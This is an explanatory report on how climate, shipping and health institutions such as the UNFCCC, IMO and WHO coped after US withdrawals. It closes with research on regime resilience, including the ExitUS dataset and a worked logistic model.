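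Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the Senate's 1992 consent is still in force, so a president could rely on it to rejoin. Sue Biniaz, a lawyer who helped design the Paris Agreement, finds this persuasive. Oona Hathaway of Yale Law School also sees a "very strong case" for rejoining without a vote, and cites earlier returns. President Carter took the country back into the International Labour Organization in 1980 without asking Congress, and Presidents George W. Bush and Biden each rejoined UNESCO. These precedents are imperfect because the United States first joined both organisations under acts of Congress, not by a two-thirds vote of the Senate.

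Michael Gerrard of Columbia Law School notes that no court has tested the theory. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, believes the Senate would have to vote again and concludes there is "no way back now". Few people expect 67 senators to support the convention soon.

Presidents have usually succeeded when leaving treaties, and a president who tried to rejoin one might well succeed too. But opponents could sue, and according to Resources, the country's status could remain uncertain beyond the current presidential term. Other governments would then have to negotiate with an American delegation whose legal position a court might overturn.

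### Who pays for the UN climate secretariat?

The convention's secretariat organises the negotiations and the reviews of national reports. Governments set its core budget at €81.5 million for 2026 and 2027, 10% more than in the previous two years. According to ThePrint, they set the United States' share of contributions at 22% and raised China's from 15% to 20%.

On 30 June 2026 the United States owed the UN climate secretariat €15.4 million, including all €8.5 million of its dues for 2026, according to the secretariat's contributions list (UNFCCC, 2026). China had not paid its €7.9 million for 2026 either. Together the two countries owed nearly three-quarters of the unpaid dues for 2026, though China owed much less from earlier years and may simply have been paying late.

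Michael Bloomberg, the American billionaire and UN climate envoy, promised in January 2025 that his foundation and other donors would cover the American share, according to Climate Home News' *After Trump's pullback, Bloomberg promises to fill US funding gap*. During the first exit he had pledged $4.5 million, according to BusinessGreen's *Michael Bloomberg pledges $4.5m to help plug UNFCCC funding gap*. UNFCCC's *Status of contributions and fees as at 15 May 2026* (2026) shows that Bloomberg Philanthropies gave $12.05 million between January and mid-May 2026, half of everything the secretariat's voluntary fund received in that period.

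The UNFCCC secretariat used €6.9 million from an unnamed donor outside government for work that the core budget would normally have covered. The sum is about four-fifths of the American dues for 2026. A funding update from the UNFCCC (2026) attributes the move to the high level of unpaid dues and the expected loss of a member's contributions. Even so, the core budget had only 67% of its money for the year by the end of June. The gift paid for staff and meetings but did not cancel the American debt, and a private donor can stop giving at any time.

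Projects that rely on voluntary contributions were already short of money. The core budget for 2024–2025 was fully funded, but the voluntary fund had received only 60% of its €215.6 million (UNFCCC 2026). The project budgets for 2026–2027 are much smaller, at €137.6 million. A quarter of the way through that period, the secretariat had 37% of the money it needed to review national reports and only 17% of the money for legal work that includes support for the Paris Agreement's compliance committee. Shortages in these areas matter because the agreement depends on the reviews of national reports.

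### Science without the American government

Any country that belongs to the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can take part in the IPCC. There is no separate membership to give up, so withdrawing means staying away. American officials missed the panel's meetings in Hangzhou in March 2025 and in Lima that October. The Hangzhou absence was the first by the United States since the panel was founded in 1988. NASA also ended its contract for the staff who supported one of the panel's three working groups.

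American scientists have not left. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from American institutions working on the next set of reports. The government nominated none of them, so they entered through other channels. Foundations and an alliance of American universities are raising money for their travel. But the government has lost its say over the wording of the summaries for policymakers, which member governments must approve. A later president could regain it by sending officials to the next meeting.

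Money is a more serious problem. The United States has supplied about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, or about $67 million, but gave nothing in 2025. When Trump cut the funding in 2017, other countries responded by giving more. In October 2025, however, the panel warned of an "accelerating decline" in contributions. A year later, scientists working on the new reports published an open letter about a funding crunch and the reports' timetable, according to *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026).

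The missing American emissions report is easier to replace, at least in part. Robbie Andrew, of the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, told Carbon Brief that outside researchers can closely estimate carbon dioxide from American energy use, as long as the government keeps publishing energy data. Emissions from farming and land use, and emissions of other gases, are much harder to estimate.

### Climate finance and national targets

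Nobody has replaced American climate finance the way Bloomberg replaced the dues. The Green Climate Fund lost $4 billion in American pledges in 2025, and speakers at the Bonn talks in June 2026 complained that it and two other funds still lacked new money. Down To Earth's *Bonn climate conference 2026* (2026) reported that delegates felt the American absence "less in empty chairs than in shrinking UNFCCC fund contributions".

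Public pledges to help developing countries with climate change fell by more than 70% in 2026, according to *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026). The United States had cancelled its largest pledges the year before, so other donors probably account for much of the fall. Several were cutting development aid for their own reasons, and it is hard to say whether they would have given more if the United States had stayed.

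The agreement also called for new national targets in 2025. The Biden administration submitted an American target in 2024, but Trump abandoned it. In October 2026 the UN's annual Emissions Gap Report estimated that the world would warm by 2.6°C this century if other countries kept their promises, 0.3°C more than the previous year's comparable estimate. In a news article on the report, *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, Harlan (2026) judges that abandoning the target was the American action with the greatest consequences for the world's climate. But ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground in fight to curb climate* (2026) describes the United States as only partly to blame for the worse outlook.

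Emissions slowed in 2025 across the G20 group of large economies, with the United States as the main exception. New data centres for artificial intelligence had raised American power demand, and a cold winter had increased fuel use for heating. Both would have happened even if the United States had stayed in the agreement.

### Belém and Antalya

The United States skipped the 2025 climate conference in Belém, Brazil. The other governments approved the secretariat's new budget there, and groups of countries formed alliances on carbon markets, phasing out fossil fuels and climate disinformation. The German environment minister, Carsten Schneider, said the conference had shown that the United States was alone in its position, according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Cooperation Will Suffer as the U.S. Disengages From International Commitments*.

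The next conference, in Antalya, Turkey, ended two days late, on 22 November 2026. It was the first since Copenhagen in 2009 to end without an overall political agreement. Oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, blocked any mention of fossil fuels in the main text. More than 130 parties, including the European Union, then refused to adopt a text that did not mention them, according to the European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026).

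Third World Network, a campaign group that speaks for developing countries, gives a different account. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for threatening to walk out. They report that many developing countries would have accepted the text even though it was weak on money.

The negotiations still produced some agreements. Governments agreed on 36 agenda items, including new arrangements for the Adaptation Fund, by the conference presidency's count, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries endorsed a goal of meeting 35% of the world's final energy demand with electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). But governments failed to agree on the programme for cutting emissions faster, guidance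 for future national targets or how the conference should make decisions.

Experts had disagreed in January about how the American absence would affect such talks. Jake Schmidt, of the environmental group NRDC, expected better results, because Trump's officials "would have only messed things up". Biniaz expected agreement to become harder, because American diplomats had often brokered compromises. The outcome in Antalya was closer to Biniaz's prediction, but it is weak evidence that the exit caused the failure. The Copenhagen talks broke down even though President Obama attended, and a delegation sent by Trump would hardly have pressed Saudi Arabia to accept language against fossil fuels. Even if the United States had remained a member, the other governments would have lacked an American administration that wanted a deal.

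No other country has left either treaty, and none appears to have announced that it will. In its September 2026 funding update, the secretariat still expected only one party to withdraw. As in 2017, governments that want to do less can do so without leaving.

### How Washington stopped a shipping rule

The United States has influenced climate policy most directly at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, where it remains a member. Ships produce about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025 the IMO's members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework. It would have limited emissions per unit of energy in a ship's fuel and charged ships that exceeded the limits, creating the first global price on greenhouse gases.

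The draft still needed formal adoption in October 2025. The United States had one vote and no veto, so it threatened the draft's supporters with tariffs, port fees, sanctions and visa restrictions. On 17 October, Saudi Arabia proposed postponing the decision for a year. The members agreed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025). Some countries that had backed the draft in April voted for the delay.

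The postponement would have been defeated if five countries had changed sides, but that might not have saved the framework. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* explains that members with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn a decision by objecting in writing. Supporters therefore needed the main shipping nations as well as a majority, but Greece, Cyprus and Japan abstained.

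The votes that changed between April and October are the best evidence that the threats worked. They don't measure how much the threats mattered, because Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters were also lobbying against the framework for their own reasons. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, also blames changes of government and unexpected conflicts for the delay.

The pressure continued a year after the postponement. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reported that the framework was still largely intact in September 2026, after another round of talks. But in the first week of December the members again put off a decision and approved the outline of a weaker package. The table draws on Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) and Gao's *Global shipping emissions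 talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026).

| | Framework of April 2025 | Outline of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on fuel emissions | Two levels, set for 2028–2035 | One level at first, splitting into two later; figures and date undecided |
| Options for a ship over the limit | Buy "remedial units" | Buy units, or invest in projects to clean up shipping |
| Use of the money | A fund that helps developing countries | Partly investments that could earn companies a return |
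| Entry into force | 2027 | 2029 at the earliest, with compliance from 2030 |

A group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed the investment option. The United States has proposed a voluntary reward scheme instead of a mandatory charge. Most members, including China, Brazil and the European Union, still prefer the original framework, but Dominguez did not want to force a vote that would divide the organisation.

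When the United States left the Paris Agreement, the other members lost its money and its emission cuts but could keep every rule they had made. At the IMO, American pressure prevented the other members from adopting a rule that most of them wanted. The United States also had a stronger motive there, because the charge would have applied to ships carrying American trade, whereas another country's Paris target imposes no direct cost on American companies.

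The members will meet again in April 2027, and Dominguez has said they will negotiate over the new text and not reopen the 2025 framework. Tonga fears the remaining disagreements will be insurmountable. ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reported that Simon Kofe, a minister from Tuvalu, has said his country may take the matter to the International Court of Justice.

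## How has the World Health Organization coped without its largest funder?

The World Health Organization (WHO) has coped mainly by shrinking. Its other members also pay higher dues, and they have not accepted that the United States has legally left. The US Department of Health and Human Services puts recent American payments to the WHO at about $680 million a year, and nobody has replaced that money. The UN climate secretariat lost far less in American dues in 2026, and a single private gift made up for most of it.

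### A right to leave that no other member has

The WHO's 1946 constitution has no procedure for withdrawal. Its drafters, Americans among them, left one out deliberately because disease crosses borders and they wanted every country to belong. Congress would not accept membership on those terms, so its joint resolution of June 1948 reserved the United States' right to leave on a year's notice with its dues paid.

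President Harry Truman enclosed the resolution with the American acceptance. In July 1948 the first World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of all members, unanimously recognised the acceptance as valid, although the British delegate noted that it was conditional. An article in the American Journal of International Law, *Trump Administration Submits Notice of U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* (2020), concludes that this vote gives the United States strong legal grounds for a right to withdraw that other members lack.

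In 1949 and 1950 the Soviet Union and six of its allies, which had no such right, announced that they were leaving the WHO. The director-general replied that he could not accept their letters as withdrawals, and the organisation treated the seven countries as inactive members. According to Fletcher's *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (2026), all seven had returned by 1956, after paying a symbolic sum for the years they had missed.

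President Trump first tried to use the American right to withdraw from the WHO during the COVID-19 pandemic. He suspended funding in April 2020, and on 18 May he gave the WHO 30 days to commit to major improvements. Eleven days later, he announced that the relationship was over. He gave formal notice on 6 July 2020, and the withdrawal would have taken effect a year later. The United States owed the WHO $99 million at the time, so a dispute over dues was likely. President Biden prevented it by retracting the notice on 20 January 2021.

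Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, and this time set no deadline for reform. The United Nations recorded the notice as of 22 January 2025. Exactly one year later, the administration declared the withdrawal complete.

### The American complaints

The administration's main complaint is about the first months of COVID-19. HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) accuses the WHO of declaring an emergency too late, playing down airborne and asymptomatic spread, and praising China despite evidence that Beijing was suppressing information. It also accuses the WHO of failing to reform afterwards. The WHO replies that it acted quickly and shared what it knew, and that no organisation or government got everything right.

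Some of the charges are overstated. In January 2020 the WHO reported that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" that the virus spread between people. Trump said that year that the WHO had announced such spread could not happen. The WHO's error was less serious than he claimed, but it still supports the complaint that the organisation relied too heavily on what Beijing told it. Peter Singer, a former adviser to the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, concedes that the WHO's decisions on the origins and transmission of the virus seem to have damaged trust, even where the science could justify them. He wants the organisation to appoint people to argue against its decisions before it makes them.

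The administration also objects that the United States, one of 194 members, paid a disproportionate share of the cost. But more than four-fifths of the American money was voluntary. Washington decided how much of it to give and usually what it was for, so it could have paid less without leaving.

The administration also objected on grounds of sovereignty. In 2025 it rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how countries report and respond to outbreaks. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. called the wording "vague and broad" and said that rejecting the amendments protected American sovereignty. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, countered that the WHO's new pandemic rules leave health policy to national governments. The WHO also points out that it never recommended lockdowns or mandatory masks or vaccines during the pandemic,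 and that governments made those decisions.

Italy shares the concern about sovereignty and opposed both the amendments and the later Pandemic Agreement, but it has remained a member. Tom Frieden, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), argues that leaving will not produce reform and gives the United States "less say and less warning".

### Has the United States legally left?

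The United States gave its year's notice but has not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025. It owes $130.3 million for each year, about $260 million in total, though later reports put the debt nearer $280 million. The Biden administration left the 2024 dues unpaid. The 1948 condition mentions only the current fiscal year, so on a narrow reading, paying half the debt might satisfy it. The State Department says the WHO's failures have already cost American taxpayers too much, according to *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

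Tedros advised members that they need not treat the withdrawal as binding until the United States pays. Kennedy and Rubio were furious and complained that the WHO would not even give back the American flag that had flown outside its headquarters.

The other members avoided a confrontation. The Executive Board, whose 34 members prepare the Assembly's work, discussed the matter in February 2026 and left it to the Assembly. In May a committee of the Assembly agreed, without debate, to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the debt remained unpaid. Nine other countries in arrears, including Nigeria and Panama, received the same warning. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* quotes Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, calling the little-noticed decision "consequential". Suspension is the ordinary penalty for a member in debt,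 so applying it implies that the other members still regard the United States as a member.

Published counts of WHO's membership now differ. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2025), a guide from an American health research group, gives 193 members, while the UN's news service still counted 194 in October 2026.

The suspension means the United States will have no vote when the Assembly chooses the next director-general in May 2027. One of the original seven candidates is Song Li, a public health official nominated by Beijing, according to Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026). Song's candidacy makes the loss of a vote awkward for the American government, which says it left the WHO partly because China had too much influence over it.

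### Where the money came from

Members' dues to the WHO depend on each country's income and population. The organisation can spend dues flexibly, but it cannot simply spend a voluntary grant for polio on something else. Decades ago dues supplied most of its income, but by 2024–25 voluntary contributions made up 83%, or $5.9 billion.

The United States paid 22% of all WHO dues, the highest share the rules allow, or $109 million to $122 million a year from 2017 to 2024. Its voluntary contributions varied far more, from $105 million in 2020 to $694 million in 2022, and tended to rise during emergencies. In 2022–23, its dues and voluntary contributions together made up 15.6% of the WHO's revenue. The commonly cited figure of 20% seems to be a share of the planned budget, and the WHO received much more than planned in those years because of COVID-19 and polio.

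The WHO's programme budget for 2026–27 is $6.2 billion, 9% less than in 2024–25. The 9% fall understates the damage because the total includes emergencies, polio eradication and special programmes. The WHO cut its planned base budget, which pays for its regular work, by 21% to $4.2 billion.

The WHO's base budget lost about $1.1 billion over two years. The United States had recently given nearly $1.4 billion in an average two-year period, but the two figures are only roughly comparable because much of that money went to emergencies and polio. KFF attributes the WHO's difficulties partly to broader changes in global finance. Even after the cuts, the organisation was $1 billion short for 2026–27 when the American notice period ended.

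The WHO has lost almost 3,000 positions, or 22% of its staff, according to KFF. Health Policy Watch puts the share at nearly 25%. The WHO has also cut back or ended some of its activities.

### Who is paying more?

The remaining members have agreed to pay more. Assessed contributions rose by 20% for 2024–25 and by another 20% for 2026–27, a combined increase of 44%. The members want these contributions to cover half of the programme budget by 2030. Tedros told the Executive Board in February 2026 that he wanted a WHO that was "no longer a contractor to the biggest donors", according to Dawn's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset*.

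Members, including the United States, had agreed on this reform in principle in 2022, so it was not a response to the American exit. But the other governments approved the second increase in dues after Trump had announced the withdrawal, when they could easily have used his decision as an excuse to back out. That is good evidence of their commitment, although the higher dues replace only a small part of what the United States gave voluntarily.

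Voluntary money has been harder to raise. In 2024, before Trump returned to office, the WHO began asking donors for $7 billion to cover the gap between the dues it expected and the cost of its plans for 2025 to 2028. Donors, including foundations, have pledged $3.8 billion, just over half of that.

China is the obvious candidate to fill the gap. At the Assembly in May 2025 it pledged $500 million over five years. Even if all of that were added to its existing contributions, $100 million a year would replace only about a seventh of the American money. China now pays the most in dues, but its voluntary contributions remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). So far it has gained standing in the organisation for fairly little money.

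### Ebola in 2026

The smaller organisation faced its first large test within months, when an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo became an international emergency in about May 2026. The outbreak involved the Bundibugyo virus, one of several that cause the disease. One month into the response, four laboratories could process nearly 1,000 samples, according to a WHO photo caption in Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026). In July the WHO added the first diagnostic test for this virus to its emergency list, which helps countries and aid agencies decide which products to buy.

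These measures did not stop the outbreak. Health Policy Watch's *Here is the ‘Final Text’ of UN Political Declaration on Pandemics* called it the fastest-spreading Ebola outbreak the world had seen. It was still an international emergency in November, and Tedros said cases had more than doubled in three months, according to International Health Policies' *IHP news 907* (2026), a newsletter from the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp.

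It is hard to say how much the American exit contributed. The WHO could still declare an emergency, expand testing and approve a new diagnostic, but it had fewer staff and less money. The United States had also recalled its experts from the organisation and closed USAID, its foreign aid agency, which could have weakened the response even if the country had remained a member. The WHO had failed before, in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 and 2015, when it had full American support.

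Influenza is one example of how the withdrawal affects the United States itself. The WHO coordinates a network of laboratories that share flu samples, and experts use the results to choose the strains for each year's vaccine. The Infectious Diseases Society of America warned that leaving this network would make it much harder to match vaccines to the viruses in circulation. The break was less complete than the government's statements suggest. CDC scientists took part in the vaccine consultation in 2025, after Trump had ordered the withdrawal, and a senior health official said such limited contact might continue. Several American states have also sought to work with the WHO directly.

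### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The WHO members' most ambitious step since Trump's order has been adopting the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. They approved it in May 2025 with 124 votes in favor, none against and 11 abstentions, including those of Italy, Israel, Russia, Poland and Iran. The United States and Argentina did not take part in the vote.

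No country can sign the treaty until the members finish an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the planned system, a country that finds a dangerous new virus would quickly share samples and genetic data through a network of laboratories. Companies could use these to develop vaccines, tests and treatments, and would provide a share of them in return. Developing countries want to be sure that they will receive the benefits if they hand over samples. Some European governments with large drug industries are wary of binding obligations on companies.

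The members missed their May 2026 deadline and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing designs under discussion in July, one from the African group and one from the European Union. Both include legally binding contracts and would have the WHO coordinate the laboratories. They differ over where samples and data should be kept, who may pass them on, and when a company's duty to share benefits begins.

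The members also disagree about how much of the contracts to settle in advance. More than 80 countries, many of them African, proposed standard contracts in December 2025. Under the alternative, the annex would set only minimum requirements, and the WHO would negotiate the rest with each manufacturer later. In November 2026 the members again promised to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

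### Did the American absence make the Agreement possible?

An American delegation sent by Trump would certainly have opposed the Agreement. Kennedy attacked it in a video message to the Assembly, and at the UN in September 2026 the United States prevented governments from adopting a pandemic text by consensus. The members may therefore have been able to agree in 2025 only because the United States had gone.

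The dates do not fit this claim well. In May 2025 the United States had given notice but would remain a member for another eight months, and it could have sent a delegation to vote. The members had been negotiating since 2021, and the United States had participated actively for most of that time. In 2024, the same governments had approved the amendments to the International Health Regulations with the United States taking part.

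The United States also could not have stopped the treaty with its own vote. The WHO's constitution requires a two-thirds majority for such agreements, so with 124 votes in favour, opponents would have needed more than 60 against. The United States might have won some of those votes with threats like those it made at the International Maritime Organization. But it could have made them from outside the WHO too, so its withdrawal does not explain why the treaty passed.

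The American absence probably made the final meeting easier and the majority larger. It has not helped with the annex, where the main division is between developing countries and Europe. The UN's news service also places the United States on the high-income countries' side, although the US government says it no longer takes part in WHO negotiations.

### Argentina follows

No government followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement, but Argentina has tried to follow it out of the WHO, announcing its departure about two weeks after Trump's order. Argentina's dues for 2024–25 were only $8 million, compared with more than $260 million for the United States, according to Health Policy Watch's *Argentina Withdraws from WHO, Executive Board Pauses Approval of New Resolutions*.

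The legal question was harder because Argentina had not reserved a right to leave. Argentina relied on the Vienna Convention's default rule for treaties without an exit clause. Tedros advised members not to accept the withdrawal notice. But in February 2026, the Executive Board adopted a proposal from Argentina and Israel that recommended recognising the departure. Israel had just told the board that it too was under pressure to leave.

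At the Assembly in May, Paraguay wanted the members to recognise Argentina's exit, while a group led by Norway wanted to leave the matter open. *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that they settled on a text that took note of Argentina's letter and found no further action "desirable". The compromise avoided setting a precedent for leaving and made it easy for a later Argentine government to return, as the Soviet bloc countries had.

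Argentina has stayed in the Pan American Health Organization, so its break with international health cooperation is only partial. It is also the only country to have followed the United States out of the WHO in more than a year, which is weak evidence of a wider movement, especially since its government was already close to Trump's.

### Bilateral deals and votes against

The United States still spends heavily on health abroad, but now prefers to deal with one government at a time. By January 2026 it had signed about 15 agreements, mostly with African countries, worth an estimated $16 billion. Doctors Without Borders, the medical aid group, criticises them as openly transactional, saying that State Department officials have told governments that health aid depends on their willingness to sign a minerals deal. In July 2026 the United States also attached conditions to its funding for Gavi,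 an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries.

The $16 billion is more than twice the WHO's two-year budget, but the two pay for different things. The WHO sets standards, gives advice and coordinates the response when a disease spreads between countries. It seldom funds health services. An agreement with Kenya, for example, can pay for clinics there and require Kenya to report outbreaks to Washington, but it gives the United States no information about outbreaks in countries without an agreement. The administration has considered building its own global system for detecting outbreaks, and Kennedy has spoken of an alternative to the WHO, but these bilateral agreements are still far from that.

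The United States also remains a member of the UN General Assembly, where it has opposed a series of health texts. The most prominent was a declaration on pandemics that governments had expected to adopt by consensus on 25 September 2026. The American delegate objected to "divisive ideologies" in the text and to its references to the unfinished annex. Fletcher (2026), in *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval*, reports that the European Union disliked the language on overriding drug patents and that India insisted the declaration must not prejudge the talks on pathogens. Those governments did not vote against it when it returned to the General Assembly in October.

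The table includes two earlier votes, from Health Policy Watch's *Near Unanimous Adoption of UN Declaration on NCDs and Mental Health* (2025) and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Four Drafts on Strengthening Global Health*.

| General Assembly text | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Chronic diseases and mental health, December 2025 | 175 | Argentina, United States | 1 |
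| Global health and foreign policy, 2025–26 session | 161 | Argentina, Russia, United States | 4 |
| Pandemic declaration, October 2026 | 153 | Argentina, Israel, United States | 2 |

American opposition kept the pandemic declaration from passing by consensus and delayed it by 17 days. American threats were far more effective against the shipping rule, but that rule would have charged companies money. The pandemic declaration is not binding, so other governments gave up little by voting for it, and Washington had less reason to punish them. The pathogen annex would impose real obligations on drug companies, many of them American, and will be a harder test if the members finish it in May 2027.

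## How often do regimes survive an American exit, and what predicts it?

The League of Nations, the Kyoto Protocol, the Paris Agreement and the WHO fared very differently after the United States refused to join them or left. These are among the best-known American exits, so they may not be typical. Political scientists have also counted exits across hundreds of institutions, partly to test two older theories about what happens to a regime without its leading state.

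### Two predictions

Hegemonic stability theory predicts that a regime will decay after its dominant state, or hegemon, leaves. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger and the political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner developed the theory in the 1970s and 1980s. Cooperation takes resources, and each government would prefer that others provide them. A hegemon can contribute more than its share and is strong enough to reward governments that keep the rules and punish those that break them. Without it, the others have less reason to contribute or comply.

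Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) argued that regimes can persist because they remain useful. As von Borzyskowski and Vabulas summarise the argument, a regime makes agreements easier to reach, gives governments information, and makes them more likely to deal with one another again, so that cheating has consequences. Maintaining an existing regime is usually easier than building a new one, so members may keep a regime they could not have created without the hegemon. Duncan Snidal added in 1985 that a few strong states can jointly take over the leader's role, and that the other members may even be better off.

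Much of this debate concerned a hegemon in decline. Heinkelmann-Wild points out in the 2025 article *Die Abkehr von Hegemonialmächten aus „ihren“ Ordnungen* that the United States could have supported the institutions it left but was unwilling to. This can be worse for the remaining members than decline, because a hegemon that is still strong can work against the regime from outside.

His own theory draws on both traditions. An exit removes money and diplomatic pressure, and it also damages the institution's legitimacy, because reluctant governments gain an excuse to ignore the rules. Each loss can worsen the other, since an organisation with less money performs worse and then finds it harder to persuade members to pay. Whether it recovers depends on the strength of the remaining members and of the institution itself.

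### How many institutions held up?

Heinkelmann-Wild's ExitUS dataset contains 166 American exits between 1945 and 2024. It covers withdrawals from organisations and agreements, complete cuts in funding, and agreements that the United States signed but did not ratify within four years. Nineteen of the exits came in Donald Trump's first term, 20 in Bill Clinton's second, when Republicans controlled Congress, and 20 in George W. Bush's first.

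An early version of the dataset, in Heinkelmann-Wild's 2021 paper, covers 115 exits up to 2020. It compares each institution in the ten years before and after the exit, or in as many years as were available, on three measures:

- **Participation:** whether the number of members or the rate of ratification held steady.
- **Commitment:** whether the remaining members made up for the missing American money or, in the case of an agreement, continued to support its rules in public.
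- **Activity:** whether the members kept meeting regularly.

An institution counts as resilient only if all three held steady or improved. By this standard, 75 of the 115 (65%) were resilient and the other 40 decayed. Organisations were resilient more often than agreements (80% compared with 55%).

Heinkelmann-Wild's two later counts, one in a journal article and one in a prize-winning essay from the same year, separate institutions that decayed from those that failed completely. In the article, an institution failed completely if every member stopped supporting it or the members dissolved it.

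| Count | Cases | Held steady | Survived but decayed | Failed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 paper | 115 | 65% | 35%, including failures | Not separated |
| 2025 journal article | 130 | 35% | 52% | 13% |
| 2025 essay | 110 | 29% | 56% | 14% |

The 2021 figures suggest that an American exit usually does an institution little harm, while the later figures suggest that most institutions survive but are weaker. The essay calls institutions remarkably resilient, and 94 of its 110 outlived the exit. But 78 of the 110 either lost support from other countries or failed.

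Most of the drop in the resilient share must come from different measures or from differences between the individual cases. Splitting the old "decay" group in two would have left the share at 65%, and the mix of cases explains only a little of the drop. Agreements, which tend to do worse, make up 78% of the cases in the journal article and 57% in the 2021 paper, but applying the 2021 success rates to the newer mix still gives about 61%. The article compares the years after an exit with only the year before it. It also looks at the share of dues that members paid and the share of signatories that ratified within four years, and it no longer counts meetings.

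The three-way coding is more useful because it distinguishes regimes that lose some funding from regimes that collapse. But a change of method can halve the share of institutions counted as resilient, so no single survival rate is very reliable. The failure rate is steadier, at about one in seven in both later counts.

The coding can also produce odd results for individual institutions. The 2021 rules would now class the WHO as decaying because nobody has filled the gap in its budget, even though its members have adopted a new treaty since the United States gave notice of withdrawal.

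A more serious problem is that the dataset contains only institutions that the United States abandoned. Other institutions also lose members and run short of money, and without knowing how often, nobody can say how much of the decay the exits caused.

### Four predictors

The 2021 paper tests four possible reasons why some institutions hold up better than others.

The paper counts an institution's potential alternative leaders, meaning powerful members that do not depend heavily on trade with the United States. For recent years, it counts the institution's G20 members instead. Such states can replace lost funding and press governments that are considering leaving to stay. They also have reason to step in because leadership brings influence and prestige.

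An institution should be more likely to decay after an American exit if the United States was indispensable to it. Heinkelmann-Wild judged indispensability case by case from newspapers, think-tank reports and academic work, asking whether cooperation was still worthwhile without the United States and whether Washington was trying to undermine that cooperation. This is the weakest of the four measures because commentators may have called the United States indispensable when the institution was already failing. The measure would then partly include the outcome it is supposed to predict.

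Institutionalisation is an index of how much authority an institution has. An institution scores higher if it has precise, binding rules, a large independent staff, and powers to monitor members, settle disputes and enforce decisions. Governments have invested more in high-scoring institutions, whose staff can also campaign to save them.

The last predictor is whether an institution deals with human rights, used as a proxy for its legitimacy. Most governments at least claim to support human rights, so abandoning such a body is embarrassing. But the measure is crude because it leaves out the legitimacy of health or climate bodies that the public values.

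All four predictors work in the expected direction and are statistically significant. In the fullest model, a one-unit rise in institutionalisation, which is probably the whole range of the index, increases the chance of resilience by 38 percentage points. Dealing with human rights adds 28 points and indispensability subtracts 29. Each additional powerful member adds only about 2.5 points, but going from none to the most in the data adds 62. It makes no clear difference whether the United States formally left or only stopped supporting the institution.

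### A worked example

A simpler version of the model uses only the four predictors. It first calculates the log-odds, a score that is zero when resilience and decay are equally likely:

Log-odds = −0.95 + 0.11 × (powerful members) − 1.91 (if the United States is indispensable) + 1.91 × (institutionalisation) + 1.72 (if the institution deals with human rights)

A log-odds score of *L* corresponds to a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*L*^).

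If the United States leaves an agreement that has ten powerful members, no connection to human rights and a score of zero for institutionalisation, the log-odds of resilience are −0.95 + 1.10 = 0.15, or a 54% chance. If the United States is also indispensable, the log-odds fall to −1.76 and the chance falls to 15%.

| Institution after the exit | Log-odds | Chance of resilience |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten powerful members | 0.15 | 54% |
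| Twenty powerful members | 1.25 | 78% |
| Ten powerful members, United States indispensable | −1.76 | 15% |
| Ten powerful members, United States indispensable, institutionalisation of one | 0.15 | 54% |

In this model, an institution would need about 17 additional powerful members to make up for indispensability, and few could find that many. A one-unit increase in institutionalisation would have the same effect.

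These percentages only illustrate how the model works. They come from 115 cases, some involving the same institution more than once, and use the more generous coding of 2021. Even if the other coefficients are exactly right, the 95% range for the indispensability coefficient puts the 15% figure between 4% and 40%.

The results also depend on how the paper measures each predictor. The number of powerful members matters, but their share of the membership does not. The institutionalisation index is significant, but a large staff, precise rules and delegated authority are not when tested separately. Heinkelmann-Wild thinks this shows that the original measures are better. A sceptic could reply that with so few cases, some measures will appear significant by chance.

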